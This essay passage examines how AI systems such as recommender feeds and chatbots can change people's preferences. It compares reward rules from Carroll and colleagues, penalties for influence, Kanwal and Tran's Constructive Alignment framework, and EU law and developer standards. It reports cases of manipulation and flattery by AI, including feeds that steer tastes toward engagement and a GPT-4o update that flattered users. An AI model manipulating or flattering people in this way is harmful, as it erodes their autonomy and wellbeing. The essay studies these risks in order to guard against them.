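Deliberation can change preferences as well as uncover them. Kanwal and Tran regard any method of eliciting preferences as an intervention that helps to form them. The choice of experts and briefing material can shape what participants want, just as the order of a feed can shape what its users want. Organisers can measure the effect of a discussion by comparing participants with a second group that is surveyed twice without one, but this doesn't show whether the discussion improved anyone's judgement.

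Some researchers would take reflection further than any real discussion could. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim for humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. An AI that did this for one person would serve wants she does not have yet and may never have. She could not check the result, because she would have to become the idealised person first. Developers would also have to decide which changes count as improvements, and a calmer version of her might not want the same things as a more passionate one.

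### Eight rules for a person who changes

Assistance games usually treat the person's reward function as fixed, so they don't specify whose judgement counts when it changes. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules for deciding this. The table applies them to Bob, who objects to conspiracy theories now but would want them if a system had already made him a believer.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | What the system should do with Bob | How the rule can fail |
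|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Show him conspiracy theories, if it counts three or more steps | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show him conspiracy theories | Ignores everything he thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he starts as one | Causes lock-in, and can push people into lives they come to dislike |
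| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Leave him alone | Rules out helping people to develop better preferences than they would have had anyway, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step, but his preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence too, and may permit little except inaction |
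| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, ignoring all later steps | Leave him alone, or keep him a believer if he is one | Permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version chosen | Somebody has to choose, and may choose badly |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of himself that Bob could become | Leave him alone | Can forbid all help |

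Extrapolated preferences are one kind of privileged reward, meaning a reward based on one chosen version of the person. Even if the right version is chosen, the person may not stay that way. Derek's ambition to be a poet, for example, leads him into a life that destroys the ambition.

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and six of the rules recommend this if he starts without the belief. For one of the six, privileged reward, the designer must also choose that version of him. But a rule that works for Bob can fail someone else. Natural shifts reward protects Bob but pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

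Carroll and colleagues applied the rules to five examples and judged whether each recommendation was desirable. Only two rules, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability, never made a recommendation they considered clearly undesirable. Constrained real-time reward avoided this by always recommending the default, which was honest news in the clickbait example and doing nothing in the other four.

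### A veto for every version of the person

Unambiguous desirability allows some influence, as long as every version of the person prefers the result to inaction. A policy π passes the test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step, including the steps at which they would be in a different state. A state is reachable if at least one of the system's possible policies could lead to it.

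Suppose a video service can choose at eleven o'clock whether to do nothing, dim the screen or switch itself off. The viewer rates these options differently when tired than when rested.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Dim the screen | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The viewer when tired | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| The viewer when rested | 10 | 14 | 20 |

Switching off fails the test because the tired viewer would lose 8, even though the rested viewer would gain 10. Dimming the screen and doing nothing both pass. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a condition called Pareto efficiency, which rules out a policy if another one that passes is at least as good for every version of the person and better for at least one. This rules out doing nothing and leaves dimming the screen.

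Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob. Each conspiracy video changes the original Bob's score for that step from 10 to −100, so any policy that shows him even one is worse for him than doing nothing. Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so the trainer can't ever nudge her to exercise under the rule. Because the rule treats both versions of a person equally, it protects Bob but also denies Diana help.

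The rule gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, so it becomes stricter as systems grow more powerful and can change people in more ways. If a feed could turn a viewer into a fanatic, the fanatic would get a veto over what the feed shows the viewer, even if that change never happened. If just one version objects to every available action, the rule forbids the system from helping at all.

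Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the person will be content either. In one of the five examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an AI can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The rule allows this because every version of him prefers two units to one. But he would have rated his original situation −1, and he rates the new one −5 once he is anxious.

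Kanwal and Tran object that because inaction always satisfies the rule, the rule would often recommend it in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, but reply that if none of a system's possible actions is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. That is a reasonable question about a new kind of video feed, but less so about a literacy programme, because some people may object to learning to read until they know how.

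The rule also requires knowing how every version of the person would judge events. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from many people, including some already in states that others might reach. For example, someone who has taken up exercise could stand in for the energised Diana, if people in the same state judge things alike.

### Penalties for changing people

A weaker approach lets a system influence people but penalises it for doing so. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender to maximise the sum of a user's engagement with the chosen items under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if shown random recommendations. A feed that changes a user's tastes scores well on current preferences, but loses points if the user would have disliked the items before the change or without it.

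| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty worked in the simulation, though it reduced current engagement under reinforcement learning from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but it is nearly 30%, which a company would notice. Compared with the short-sighted recommender without a penalty, however, the loss is only about 8%. The higher total is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to raise it. More encouragingly, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the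 recommender on a model learned from past choices, without access to the true rules of the simulation.

The hardest part is choosing the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the system. Using a person's initial preferences treats every change as harmful, including changes that come from growing up. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all the available content and freely direct their own development. No such people exist, so the researchers used random recommendations instead. But a viewer without a feed might read a newspaper or see his friends rather than watch random videos, and these activities would change him too. If nearly everybody used the same feed, a company would also struggle to find comparable people it had not affected.

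The choice of baseline can determine whether a system is allowed. Suppose the pupil who came to rate mathematics 8 out of 10 would have stayed at 2 without a tutor and reached 7 with a human one. Her AI tutor has shifted her preferences by 6 points compared with no tuition, but by only 1 point compared with a human tutor. A limit of 3 points would forbid the AI tutor under the first comparison and allow it under the second. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which is sensible but assumes that tuition is a good influence.

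### Governing the path of preferences

Kanwal and Tran propose a broader approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They think systems will inevitably shape people's preferences, so developers should govern how those preferences change over time. Their model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions. It also tracks the design of the interaction, such as autoplay or the wording of a question, because designers' choices here can influence people whatever the algorithm does.

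The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole path, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how far the system may set a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person may regret the path at the end.
- Bounded influence limits both the total change in their preferences and the speed of the change, compared with a baseline.
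- Epistemic integrity forbids making the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

An epistemic integrity constraint could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which their scores alone could not. The conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to exercise would not mislead Diana. Someone would have to judge which theories are false, and Kanwal and Tran recommend caution where the evidence is limited. The constraint also would not protect people from a feed that changes them with true but unrepresentative stories, unless the false impression those stories create is counted as an error.

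Bounded influence currently compares a person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under the baseline, so it can miss shifts that cancel out on average. If a feed were equally likely to push a political moderate to the far left or the far right, the expected position would stay in the centre and the measured influence would be zero. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of outcomes would detect the change.

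*Constructive Alignment* proposes a framework, but Kanwal and Tran have not built or tested a system that follows it. They leave open how to measure preferences, which baselines to use and how strict the limits should be. They suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A tool that converts miles to kilometres would have none to meet, while a companion chatbot that somebody talks to every night would have many.

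### Controls, laws and published standards

Platforms can give users more control over what they see, but the controls have to work. A 2022 Mozilla Foundation study examined YouTube's controls using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented about 43%. Platforms can also rank posts by users' stated preferences. In an audit of Twitter, this produced a less angry feed but showed fewer posts from political opponents.

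The European Union already requires some user control. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests. These large platforms must also assess and reduce risks to public debate and mental well-being, including risks from their recommenders.

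A feed without profiling helps people who would rather not have an algorithm choose for them. But the experiment on X suggests that switching to one may not undo what the algorithm has already done, so offering the choice when people first join would probably do more good than offering it years later.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

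These conditions fit a chatbot that tricks somebody into handing over their savings, but they fit a gradual change of taste less well. A man who comes to enjoy angry political videos may never make a harmful decision that a court could trace to the feed, and each evening he chooses videos that he now wants to watch.

Some developers have published standards that go further than the law. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the models not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code and has no wish to learn to write it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, also discourages flattery. In late 2025 OpenAI added that the models should support users' connections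 with other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

A written standard doesn't ensure that a model meets it. OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic in the February 2025 Model Spec, but two months later it released a GPT-4o update that flattered people. Publishing the standard still allows outsiders to test models against it. They can test for flattery with a few hundred conversations. Finding out whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on the assistant is harder, because testers would have to follow the same people for months and ask them again after a period without it.
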